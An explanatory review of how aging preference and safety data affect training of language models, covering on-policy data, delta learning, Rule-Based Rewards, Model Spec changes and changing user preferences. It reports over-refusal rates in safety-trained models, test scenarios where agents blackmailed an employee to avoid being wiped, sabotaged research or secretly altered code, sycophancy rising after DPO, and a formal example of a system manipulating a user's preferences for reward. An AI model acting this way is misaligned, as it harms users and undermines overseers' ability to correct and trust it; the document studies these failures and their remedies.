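*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained three models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset from 2023. One version of the data used UltraFeedback's stored answers and the other used newly generated ones. The score is the percentage of times the model's answer beats a reference answer, corrected for length, on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions.

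| Model | Score before training | Change with stored answers | Change with fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.59 | +3.14 | +9.45 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.12 | +12.65 | +5.58 |
| Phi-2 | 5.81 | +0.16 | −1.60 |

Fresh answers were three times as useful as stored ones for the strongest model, but stored answers were better for the other two. For Zephyr, one of those two, the result reversed in a second round. After training on stored answers, it gained 12.51 points from fresh answers and only 3.00 from more stored ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality answers to refine its behaviour. A weak model's own answers may all be poor in similar ways, so it learns little from comparing two of them.

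Whether fresh answers work better than stored ones also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback prompts and compared results by task within AlpacaEval 2. Fresh answers scored 5.72 points higher than stored ones in mathematics and 7.02 higher in coding, but 2.85 lower in creative writing and 3.29 lower in personal recommendations. With the number of pairs held constant, an equal mix of the two scored highest overall, at 29.4, compared with 27.9 for stored answers alone and 27.3 for fresh ones alone. For an early version of Tulu 3, the mix scored 20.6, compared with 14.2 for stored answers and 15.2 for fresh ones.

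In both studies, a single reward model labelled the stored and the fresh answers, so preference drift can't explain the differences. This is some of the cleanest evidence that the source of the answers matters by itself. However, models supplied all the judgements, so it's less certain that people would see the same differences.

Stored answers do worse in some other settings. *CroCo* (2026), a study of training in several languages, found that a nine-billion-parameter model improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own answers, but gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, from another model's answers. The other model was much smaller, which may account for part of the gap. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a practical compromise of generating one batch of fresh answers before training and mixing it with stored data, which avoids the need to keep a judge available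 throughout training.

### Are old answers too weak to teach?

Models have improved so much that the "good" answer in an old preference pair may now be worse than anything the model being trained would write. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, comes closest to confirming that this is a problem. It found that training the model to imitate more answers from Qwen3 32B, then a recent model, "outright hurts" its performance. Olmo 3's preference data also reused 32,778 prompts from the older UltraFeedback dataset, out of 200,000 in total, but with newly generated answers.

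*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a similar concern about reward models. About 50,000 of its 82,000 preference pairs came from two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The developers added pairs in which a stronger model wrote the bad answer and a weaker model wrote the good one, because the reward model would have learned little from easier pairs.

A dataset's age alone is a poor guide to its value. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) ranks public preference datasets by the average score of reward models trained on them across seven benchmarks. The older UltraFeedback dataset scores 68.8, close to the 69.4 for a dataset made for an Olmo 2 model in 2025 and well above the 61.7 for 100,000 human choices from the Arena website.

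*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of old answers. They removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, then trained the larger Llama 3.1 8B on the remaining pairs, all from weaker, older models. Imitating the preferred answers lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. DPO also pushes a model away from the worse answer, and the difference between the two answers can show the model how to improve even when both are poor.

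Geng and colleagues also tested when this works by training an early Tulu 3 model on pairs of answers from two models of different sizes, always treating the larger model's answer as better. When the preferred answers came from a model about as good as Tulu, Tulu's average score rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly more than with its own preference data, which came from much stronger models. When they came from a model 11 points worse than Tulu, the gain was only about 2 points. Gains also grew with the difference in quality between the two answers, up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off.

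So an old preference pair can still help train a new model if its better answer is clearly better than the other one and not far below the quality of the model's own answers. But most of these tests used questions with correct answers, such as arithmetic, where the better answer in 2023 is still the better one now. The result is weaker evidence about matters of taste.

The same tendency that lets a model improve on old answers could also exaggerate an old preference. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two, it used 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training on pairs in which one apology is preferred to none could similarly make a model apologize much more in messages to managers.

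Stored pairs can teach habits unrelated to quality as well. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a stylistic feature, such as bullet points, that appears in a share p of the preferred model's answers and a share q of the other's. Someone who looked only at that feature could guess the label correctly with probability

½ + ½ · |p − q|

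If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, bullet points alone predict the label 75% of the time, even if they make no difference to quality. More data from the same two models doesn't fix this, but pairs from a varied pool of models help because the model that uses more bullet points is then sometimes the one rejected. In a test on a small Olmo 2 model, data from a varied pool raised the average score by 4.80 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 on average.

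That conflicts with Geng and colleagues' finding that a single pair of models worked as well as the original data for a larger Olmo 2 model. The difference in model size may explain the conflict, but neither study settles the matter. The formula also implies a risk for datasets that span several years. If newer models usually wrote the preferred answers and older models the rejected ones, the writing style typical of each year would predict the label.

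These habits can affect safety. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. The rate was higher after training on answers from one fixed pair of models than after training on pairs that GPT-4.1 had chosen from a pool of 23 models.

Training on stored data can fail for reasons other than the answers it contains. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes how Olmo 3's stored pairs at first made another open model less accurate. Switching off two mechanisms that balance work between parts of the network fixed the problem without changing the pairs.

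### Telling policy shift from preference drift

When users dislike answers that a reward model scores highly, either people's preferences or the answers may have changed. A developer can't tell which from accuracy on held-out pairs as old as the training data. For example, Dou and colleagues' reward models had similar accuracy on old held-out pairs with and without their method, but the spread of scores on new answers was quite different.

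To find out, the developer can ask present-day annotators to judge two sets of pairs. One is a bridge sample, which consists of old pairs that annotators judge again under present conditions. The other contains answers from the current policy. Here are some invented results, for a reward model that was 72% accurate on held-out pairs in 2024, when two annotators agreed 75% of the time:

| Measurement in 2026 | If only the answers changed | If only preferences changed |
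|---|---|---|
| New annotators agree with the old labels | 74% | 60% |
| Reward model predicts their choices on old pairs | 71% | 58% |
| Reward model predicts their choices on new answers | 56% | 58% |

If only the policy has shifted, the new annotators agree with the old labels about as often as the original annotators agreed with each other, and the reward model fails only on the new answers. If preferences have drifted, the reward model also does worse on the old pairs. If agreement with the old labels has fallen and the reward model does even worse on new answers than on old ones, both changes have probably happened.

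The new pairs might also just be harder to judge, because a better policy writes fewer bad answers. To check, the developer needs at least two annotators per new pair. If they agree with each other a share A of the time, and every pair divides opinion equally, the best possible accuracy is

(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If two annotators agree 70% of the time, a perfect reward model would match 82% of an annotator's labels, so 56% accuracy is a clear failure. If they agree only 55% of the time, a perfect model would match just 66%, and much of the apparent failure comes from answers that people can hardly tell apart.

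The test assumes the same guidelines and mix of annotators as before, since differences between old and new annotators can be mistaken for a change in preferences. It also can't detect drift in preferences about something that didn't differ between the answers in the old pairs. No pair from 2024 shows whether people wanted a chatbot to send the message by itself, so a change of opinion about that would look like policy shift. In that case the developer needs judgements on the new answers anyway.

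How to treat the old data depends on the diagnosis. After policy shift, the old labels are still correct for the old answers, so the developer can keep them and add labels for new answers. After preference drift, keeping the old labels at full weight pulls the model back toward the earlier preference. MetaRM would make this worse by applying the outdated preference more confidently to the new answers.

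## Safety data made for earlier rules and earlier uses

A developer can turn a correct label into a wrong one by rewriting the guidelines, even if people's opinions and the model's answers stay the same. This matters most for safety data, because developers revise what a model should refuse as models become more capable and people find new uses for them. A new use can also leave safety data incomplete. If every example is a conversation, none shows what a model should do when it can send emails and delete files.

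### The same answers under two rulebooks

Suppose a content moderator pastes a message containing an ethnic slur into a chatbot and asks whether it counts as hate speech. Answer A apologises briefly and refuses, while answer B explains why the message is hateful. Under version 3 of the developer's guidelines, annotators should prefer a refusal whenever a message contains a slur, so a careful annotator picks A. Under version 4, the model may classify hateful text, so the same annotator picks B, and each label is correct under the version in force when it was made.

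A reward model trained on equal numbers of labels favoring refusal and labels favoring an answer would score the two equally, which matches neither version of the guidelines. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* warns that if the company's safety policies change, the feedback already collected "might become outdated, requiring new data".

A guideline change is easier to handle than preference drift in one respect. The developer knows when the guidelines changed and roughly which requests are affected, but gets no such notice when people's opinions change. If each label records the guideline version it was made under, the developer can pick out the labels to check.

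Guidelines can also omit a point that later turns out to matter. In an OpenAI experiment, some annotators who ranked answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. The annotators had broken no rule, but their labels become wrong once a developer adds a rule about local phone numbers.

### Rule-Based Rewards

One remedy is to store the rules as text and have a language model apply them, instead of storing thousands of judgements people made under the rules. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI says it has used the method since launching GPT-4.

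The method starts from two documents. A content policy defines which requests are unsafe, and a behaviour policy sets out how the model should respond to each kind. The example policies in the paper cover erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, with three types of response:

- a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help
- a soft refusal, used for self-harm, which acknowledges the user's feelings but still declines to provide methods
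- compliance, which also applies to requests near the boundary, such as classifying hateful text

Mu and colleagues break these policies into propositions, yes-or-no statements about an answer such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". Whether a proposition counts for or against an answer depends on the type of response. For example, a soft refusal must encourage the user to seek professional help, but a hard refusal should not. If the developer moved some requests from hard to soft refusal, any old label on those requests that penalised such encouragement would become wrong.

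A language model called the grader then reads the prompt, the answer and a description of the policy. It judges each proposition separately, and the method uses the probability it gives to "yes". Mu and colleagues had noticed that language models judge one narrow feature more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy. They labelled 518 answers by hand to refine the grader's instructions. On those answers, the largest grader was correct about 93.6% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the next size down.

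During reinforcement learning, the score for an answer y to a prompt x is

total(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Nφ_N(x, y)

Here r is the score from an ordinary reward model, which in the main experiments was trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is a feature that the grader supplies, usually the probability that a proposition is true, and each w is its weight. A few extra features combine the propositions into overall classes, such as "ideal" or "disallowed".

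To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these might be one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with forbidden content. The fitting procedure then minimises, over all pairs where one answer should beat the other,

max(0, 1 + total(worse answer) − total(better answer))

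This loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Here is an invented example for a dangerous request, with weights of +1 for refusing, −1.5 for criticising the user and −3 for forbidden content:

| Answer | Reward model | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 0.2 | +1.0 | 1.2 |
| Refusal that lectures the user | 0.5 | +1.0 − 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Dangerous answer | 1.5 | −3.0 | −1.5 |

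The helpfulness score alone would rank the dangerous answer first. With the rules added, each answer scores more than 1 point above the next, so the loss is zero. There are only about 20 weights per type of response, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. If the developer later decides that the model should answer some of these requests, they can apply the rules for compliance instead and train again without more work from annotators.

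### How well the rules worked

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. One learned only from data about helpfulness. Another also learned from human safety labels, by annotators who had spent several months labelling similar prompts under similar instructions. The third used Rule-Based Rewards. Members of the research team then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them:

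| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on human labels refused about 15% of safe requests, including one for advice on stealing a base in baseball. Rule-Based Rewards nearly eliminated these refusals but led to a few unsafe answers. The F1 score averages the first two columns, giving equal weight to both failings, but a developer who worries more about dangerous answers might weight them differently. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations, automated grading found 99.8% of answers safe with human labels, 96.0% with Rule-Based Rewards and 69.3% with neither.

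The human labels needed repair before they worked even this well. The first model trained on them refused every safe request in the test. The guidelines had told annotators to collect varied answers, but not how many safe prompts should include an unnecessary refusal that annotators could rate as bad. Only a third did, so the reward model was trained on about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The researchers fixed this by adding unnecessary refusals to the data by hand. The labels all followed the current guidelines and made up only 1% of the reward model's data, so gaps in a dataset can do great damage even when nothing in it is out of date.

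In one experiment that dealt directly with age, researchers trained a smaller model with a reward model that had learned from outdated safety data, and the smaller model refused many safe requests. Adding Rule-Based Rewards made it safer and reduced those refusals by about 10 percentage points. This is evidence that current rules can partly correct a reward model built on old labels. It doesn't show how much harm the labels' age did, because a model of the same size trained on current human labels also refused too much. Adding the rules to that model reduced refusals by 16 points. The paper doesn't specify how old the outdated data was or which rules had changed.

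### Rules that a model reads

Later methods give the written policy to the model itself. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, teaches reasoning models the text of the company's safety rules so that they can recall and reason about the relevant rules before answering. gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, is a classifier that takes a developer's policy as input along with the text to classify.

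If a developer edits the classifier's policy, the new wording applies to the next message. A policy that a model learned in training stays the same until the developer retrains the model. The same is true of Rule-Based Rewards, because the grader uses the rules only during training. OpenAI says developers can update those rules quickly, "without the need for extensive retraining". This is quicker than collecting new labels, but the deployed model still needs another round of reinforcement learning before its behaviour changes.

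When OpenAI updated its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, the published rules were newer than the behaviour of the models in use. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, announces a version built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The company wants models to exercise good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. But it also says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

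OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times. Nine months after the first version, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented a major update that emphasised the freedom to explore ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". The invented label from February 2024 predates every version, since the first appeared that May.

It's hard to say how many labels such a revision makes wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found them similar in philosophy and practice. In one change, the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions moved from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. Suppose a user tells an agent to tidy a shared folder without reporting which files it moved. Under the old version, an annotator might have preferred an agent that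 reported the moves anyway, and under the new one an agent that followed the instruction. However, Mowshowitz also reports an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

The revision also removes most of the detailed guidance on style, and models should now adapt their style to what people prefer. This could make a model more dependent on old labels, because without a written rule about tone, it has to get its idea of a good tone from somewhere else. A user's instructions and earlier conversations may help, but for a new user the obvious source is preference data, including the choice of an apologetic message in February 2024.

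### Why new text doesn't remove old habits

Rewriting a policy leaves several older components in place. Rule-Based Rewards still include r, the score from a reward model trained on older preference data. Suppose r has learned from old safety labels to score a refusal 2 points above a helpful answer to some question, and the developer now wants the model to answer it. For the fitting loss to reach zero, the rules must score the answer at least 3 points above the refusal. The weights can be large enough for this, but only if the developer has listed the request as one the model should comply with. On questions that the rules don't cover, the reward depends only on r.

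The grader is also a model trained at a particular time. Its instructions can define "judgmental", but in unclear cases it relies on what it learned about the word in training. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, larger graders led to fewer unnecessary refusals under the same rules. A developer who replaces the grader may therefore change the model's behaviour without editing the rules or the grader's instructions. But the developer can run a new grader over every stored answer within days, whereas the annotators of February 2024 may no longer be available.

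Rules also work best for behaviour that is easy to describe. Mu and colleagues note that it would be much harder to write propositions for a good essay, and suggest using human preference data for such qualities. Most of what people like about a message to a manager is probably also hard to capture in propositions. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe that developers around the world have begun to publish specifications for their models, but that there is little independent guidance on how to write them.

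### Chat training for models that became agents

Safety data can also fall short when the rules stay the same but the model is used for a new kind of work. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests where they acted as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. In one test, a model that handled a company's email learned that an employee called Kyle planned to wipe the model and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the plan.

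*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) seeks to explain why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. The vast majority of the data used to train those models to be helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat with no agentic tool use. Such data had been enough for earlier models, which people used mostly for chat. It covered a smaller part of what the Claude 4 models did, though nothing in it had become false.

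The team concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible for such behaviour, after considering whether the training had accidentally rewarded it or the models had picked it up while learning other skills. They think that where safety training gave no guidance, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted like an AI in science fiction. This fits the result of a related test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

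They also found that misbehaviour fell during further reinforcement learning, even in a model trained without any of their new data. That counts against the idea that safety training rewarded blackmail. It is weaker evidence about the other alternative, because the run used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, not tasks that teach coding or mathematics.

#### Training on the test, and training on advice

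In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 received additional training, measured in tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Three tests measured how often it misbehaved when it had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Agents that resist temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
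| The same, with answers that explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers first had Claude generate thousands of scenarios much like the tests, and kept about 10,000 records in which the model did nothing wrong. Training on them had surprisingly little effect. Choosing the records with the preference model that Anthropic was using for RLHF at the time worked even worse. The researchers believe that this model, like Claude, had a poor sense of what appropriate behaviour looks like in such settings. An older preference model can thus have the same gap as the older data, and using it to select new examples can make them less effective.

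For the better version, the researchers added instructions when generating the model's answers, such as to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training. The model did nothing wrong in either set of records, but with the instructions it more often discussed its values and reasons.

In the advice data, by contrast, it is the user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight. The model has no tools and only gives advice. After drafting each answer, Claude reread it alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote it to fit. Without this revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. The constitution shaped the training data directly, but the trained model keeps the habits it learned from that version of the text.

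The advice data needed about 1/28 as many tokens as the scenarios modelled on the test to achieve the same result. Models trained on it also did better on a separate automated audit of many kinds of behaviour, while training on the test-like scenarios did not improve audit results. Anthropic saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such scenarios. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

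#### Documents, stories and unused tools

In another set of experiments, the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. This drop can't be compared directly with the fall from 22% to 1%, because the team started from a model at an earlier stage of training and measured only blackmail.

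Another experiment came closest to filling the original gap. Kutasov and colleagues took chat-based safety tasks, in most of which a user makes a harmful request, added descriptions of tools, and made the system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation) longer and more varied. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. When the researchers mixed these tasks with the original ones, performance on the tests improved somewhat faster. They call the improvement "small but significant" in their results, but write in their introduction that misbehaviour fell substantially. Because they changed the tools and system prompts together, the experiment can't show how much the tools contributed.

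Anthropic has applied these techniques to every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the original tests. The company also improved its data and rewards in other ways during that period, so the techniques may not fully explain this result. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for new failures that found simulated situations where several companies' 2026 models still behaved badly, for example by secretly altering code.

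### Rare cases and missing cases

Researchers in medicine face a similar question when they run a trial in one population and want to know whether a drug will work in another. This is the problem of transportability, which the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim formalised in 2011. In its simplest form, the researcher divides people or situations into kinds, z, and calculates

average in the new setting = Σ (average among cases of kind z) × (share of kind z in the new setting)

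The sum runs over all kinds. If a trial enrolled mostly young people but most patients are old, the researcher gives more weight to the old people in the trial. Each case of kind z gets the weight

share in the new setting / share in the data

This calculation assumes that cases of the same kind behave the same way in both settings, and that every kind that occurs in the new setting also occurs in the data. The second assumption is called overlap. A trial with few old people can still support an imprecise estimate for them, but a trial with none can't.

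Here are some invented figures for a developer with 10,000 safety examples, mostly from chat, whose model now often works as an agent:

| Kind of case | Examples | Share of examples | Share in use | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for harmful information in a chat | 9,800 | 98% | 40% | 0.41 |
| A user asks an agent to do something harmful with tools | 200 | 2% | 50% | 25 |
| An agent working alone finds a harmful way to reach its goal | 0 | 0% | 10% | none |

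For requests to agents, reweighting works at a price. The 200 examples now carry more than half of the total weight, so any mistakes or oddities in them matter a great deal. A standard measure of the cost is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which is about 640 here. The 10,000 examples are therefore about as informative as 640 that matched the first two kinds of use.

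For the agent working alone, the weight would be 10% divided by zero. Suppose the developer has measured that the model misbehaves in 1% of the first two kinds of case. These make up 90% of use, so they contribute 0.9 percentage points to the overall rate. The remaining 10% of use could contribute anything from 0 to 10 points, so the overall rate is between 0.9% and 10.9%, and collecting more chat examples wouldn't narrow that range.

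The attack collections that developers use to test safety training also become outdated, because a model can resist every attack in an old collection and still fail against a new attack.

To go further without new data, the developer has to assume that something carries over from the cases they have. *Teaching Claude Why* shows that this sometimes works, since its advice data contained no agents but still changed how agents behaved. Transportability theory suggests this is possible because overlap depends on how the developer divides cases into kinds. Advice to a user and the blackmail test don't overlap if the kinds are "chat" and "agent", but both belong to the kind "someone could reach a goal by breaking rules or evading oversight". A model whose behaviour depended only on that feature would apply what it learned from the advice data to the blackmail test.

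But a developer can't choose which feature the model learns. The records of agents resisting temptation had the same broad feature and closely resembled the tests, yet the habits the model learned from them carried over poorly to other situations. The model may have learned to recognise a certain kind of scenario rather than to respect oversight in general. Answers that gave reasons may have worked better because the reasons mention the broad feature explicitly. This reading is plausible, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

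Such success may also be unusual. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*. *Teaching Claude Why* tested many datasets and highlighted those that generalised surprisingly well, and its less successful attempts look much like the pattern Lindsey describes.

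*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. In the study, AI agents devised training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each problem already had public tests, which the agents could use to tell good methods from bad ones. In February 2024, the developer of the invented chatbot had no test of whether the chatbot should ask before sending a message to someone's manager, because the chatbot couldn't yet send one.

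## Which period's preferences a model should follow

Even a developer who knew exactly what users wanted in February 2024 and what they want in December 2026 would still have to decide which of these preferences the model should follow. Developers can test whether the newest data best predicts what users will choose next month, and it usually does, but whether a model should give people whatever they will choose is a value judgement.

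*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Her latest preference is clear, but she had asked the assistant in advance not to follow it.

### A user whose preferences can change

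Most alignment methods assume a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues use a family of them instead:

R_θ(s, a, s′)

In a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), the reward for an action depends on the user's state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change both the situation and θ, and a user with a different θ may judge the same change in the situation differently. A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by the standards of every θ that the user could reach.

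In their main example, an AI system can either show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it does nothing, he returns to his ordinary self. He judges the two actions like this:

| | Show theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose we score each round by Bob's preferences at the time. Over ten rounds, doing nothing scores 10 × 10 = 100. Showing theories every time scores −100 in the first round and 100 in each of the other nine, totaling 800. The system gets a much higher score by changing Bob into someone who likes what it does. Over only two rounds, showing theories would total 0 and doing nothing 20, so the manipulation scores higher only when there are enough rounds.

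Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Best policy for ordinary Bob | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is in each round | Show theories | It rewards changing the user |
| Final | Bob as he is at the end | Show theories | It ignores everything he wanted earlier |
| Initial | Bob as he was at the start | Do nothing | It locks in the starting preferences |
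| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the system | Do nothing | It gives up on helping him improve his preferences |
| Constrained real-time | Bob in each round, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | Do nothing | Inaction may be the only option left |
| Myopic | Bob now, looking one round ahead | Do nothing | It misses long-term costs |
| Privileged | One version of Bob, chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose correctly |
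| Unambiguous | Every version of Bob must do at least as well as with an inactive system | Do nothing | Inaction may be the only option left |

The initial objective protects Bob, who starts out ordinary, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him that way and pull him back if he recovered. Following a user's initial preferences can also change him. Derek most wants to be a poet, though he would hate the life. The system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he would later rate each round at −10. A system using the myopic objective would serve clickbait, because people enjoy it at first and lose trust in the system only later.

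Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF resembles the final objective, since annotators judge an answer after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them. Training against a fixed reward model can resemble the initial objective. Regularly collecting new labels may not solve the problem, because a user who has become a conspiracy theorist will ask for more theories in every round.

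Carroll and colleagues describe a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge when tired, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with the later Diana but with the earlier, ordinary Bob. Because the numbers are the same, no rule that uses only them can give both answers. A fuller description of the two cases could distinguish them, but someone would have to decide which facts to include.

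### The case for each choice

Present preferences have a strong claim because the person who holds them has to live with the result. If an office worker in December 2026 wants a plain message to a manager, it would be odd for the model to add an apology because an annotator liked apologies in 2024. However, a present preference may not last long. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. Others read fixed text written by AI. Afterwards, those who had chatted gave 0.31 to 0.43 points more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, on the questionnaire's scale. By the next task, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared, so a label collected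 straight after the chat would have recorded a short-lived preference.

Examples like this are a reason to follow considered judgements instead, meaning what people would want if they were rested and well informed. People often disown choices they made when tired or misled, so ignoring those choices can be more respectful than obeying them. Ideal observer theory is the extreme version of this idea in philosophy, and it judges things as someone impartial, calm and fully informed would. No annotator can be that person, so the developer has to work out which recorded choices were mistakes. In the kidney-allocation study, researchers couldn't tell from the choices alone whether people's later answers reflected fatigue or practice. Carroll and colleagues also cite work showing that learning people's biases from their behaviour is impossible in general. A developer would need outside assumptions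 about error, and could too easily use them to discard labels it disliked.

Alice's request supports a different position, that some commitments should stay fixed when opinions shift. Her rule is useless unless it still applies when she wants fast food. Many countries similarly make constitutional rights harder to change than ordinary laws. In safety data, a rule against helping people build biological weapons shouldn't lapse because this year's annotators find refusals annoying. But a label doesn't become a commitment just because it is old, and the annotator who picked an apologetic message in 2024 wasn't committing to that preference for the future. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that following a snapshot of preferences can misrepresent people's longer-term commitments, and this applies to old snapshots as much as new ones.

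Users or institutions could also make the choice themselves. Since the formal analysis leaves the question open, it seems fairer for the people affected to decide than for a developer to decide by choosing a dataset. *Who's in Charge?* argues that assistants should treat values as something each person must discover, instead of embodying predetermined good ones. A setting could let Alice decide whether her rule ends immediately or only after a day's delay. But it would still be unclear whether her earlier or later self should control the setting, and one user's settings can't settle matters that affect other people. Public institutions can settle those matters, but they are slow. Companies can act faster, but Carroll and colleagues point out that their economic incentives will often conflict with users' welfare.

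A model can follow present preferences in some cases and fixed commitments in others. For the tone of a message, present preferences seem clearly best, because a mistake mostly affects the user, who can ask for a new draft. For dangerous requests, a mistake harms other people, which favours fixed commitments. The hardest cases are those like Alice's, where both the commitment and the wish to break it concern only her.

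### Learning from the direction of moral change

Fixed commitments can preserve moral errors as well as protect against them. A model permanently committed to the majority view of a slave-owning society would have kept defending slavery. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that alignment methods learn from how moral views have changed, so that a model doesn't just reinforce the views of its own time.

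They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, almost all of it in English, and used it to train two sizes of Llama 3 model for each century. These 18 models stand in for people of the past. A set of 5,104 questions summarises each model's values as 19 numbers. A separate model then moves through the centuries, learning from the preferences of each stand-in, and faces three tests:

- *Follow* measures how close its values are to those of the current century.
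- *Predict* gives extra credit for being close to the values of later centuries.
- *Coevolve* also trains the stand-ins on the model's answers, then measures how close the stand-ins come to the values of later centuries.

The simplest method retrains the model on each century's preferences as they arrive. The alternative extrapolates from past labels on the same pairs of answers. For instance, if support for an answer rose from 30% to 50% in a century, a straight-line forecast for the next century is 70%. These are the best results with DPO for each method, where higher is better:

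| Method | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on each century's preferences | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Extrapolate one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Extrapolate two centuries ahead, with a more complex trend | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Extrapolation did slightly worse than retraining even on Predict, the test designed to reward it, but the more complex version did better on Coevolve. With RLHF, the more complex version beat retraining on both Follow and Predict. But both extrapolation methods damaged the RLHF model so badly on Coevolve that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory" and say that their stand-ins have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

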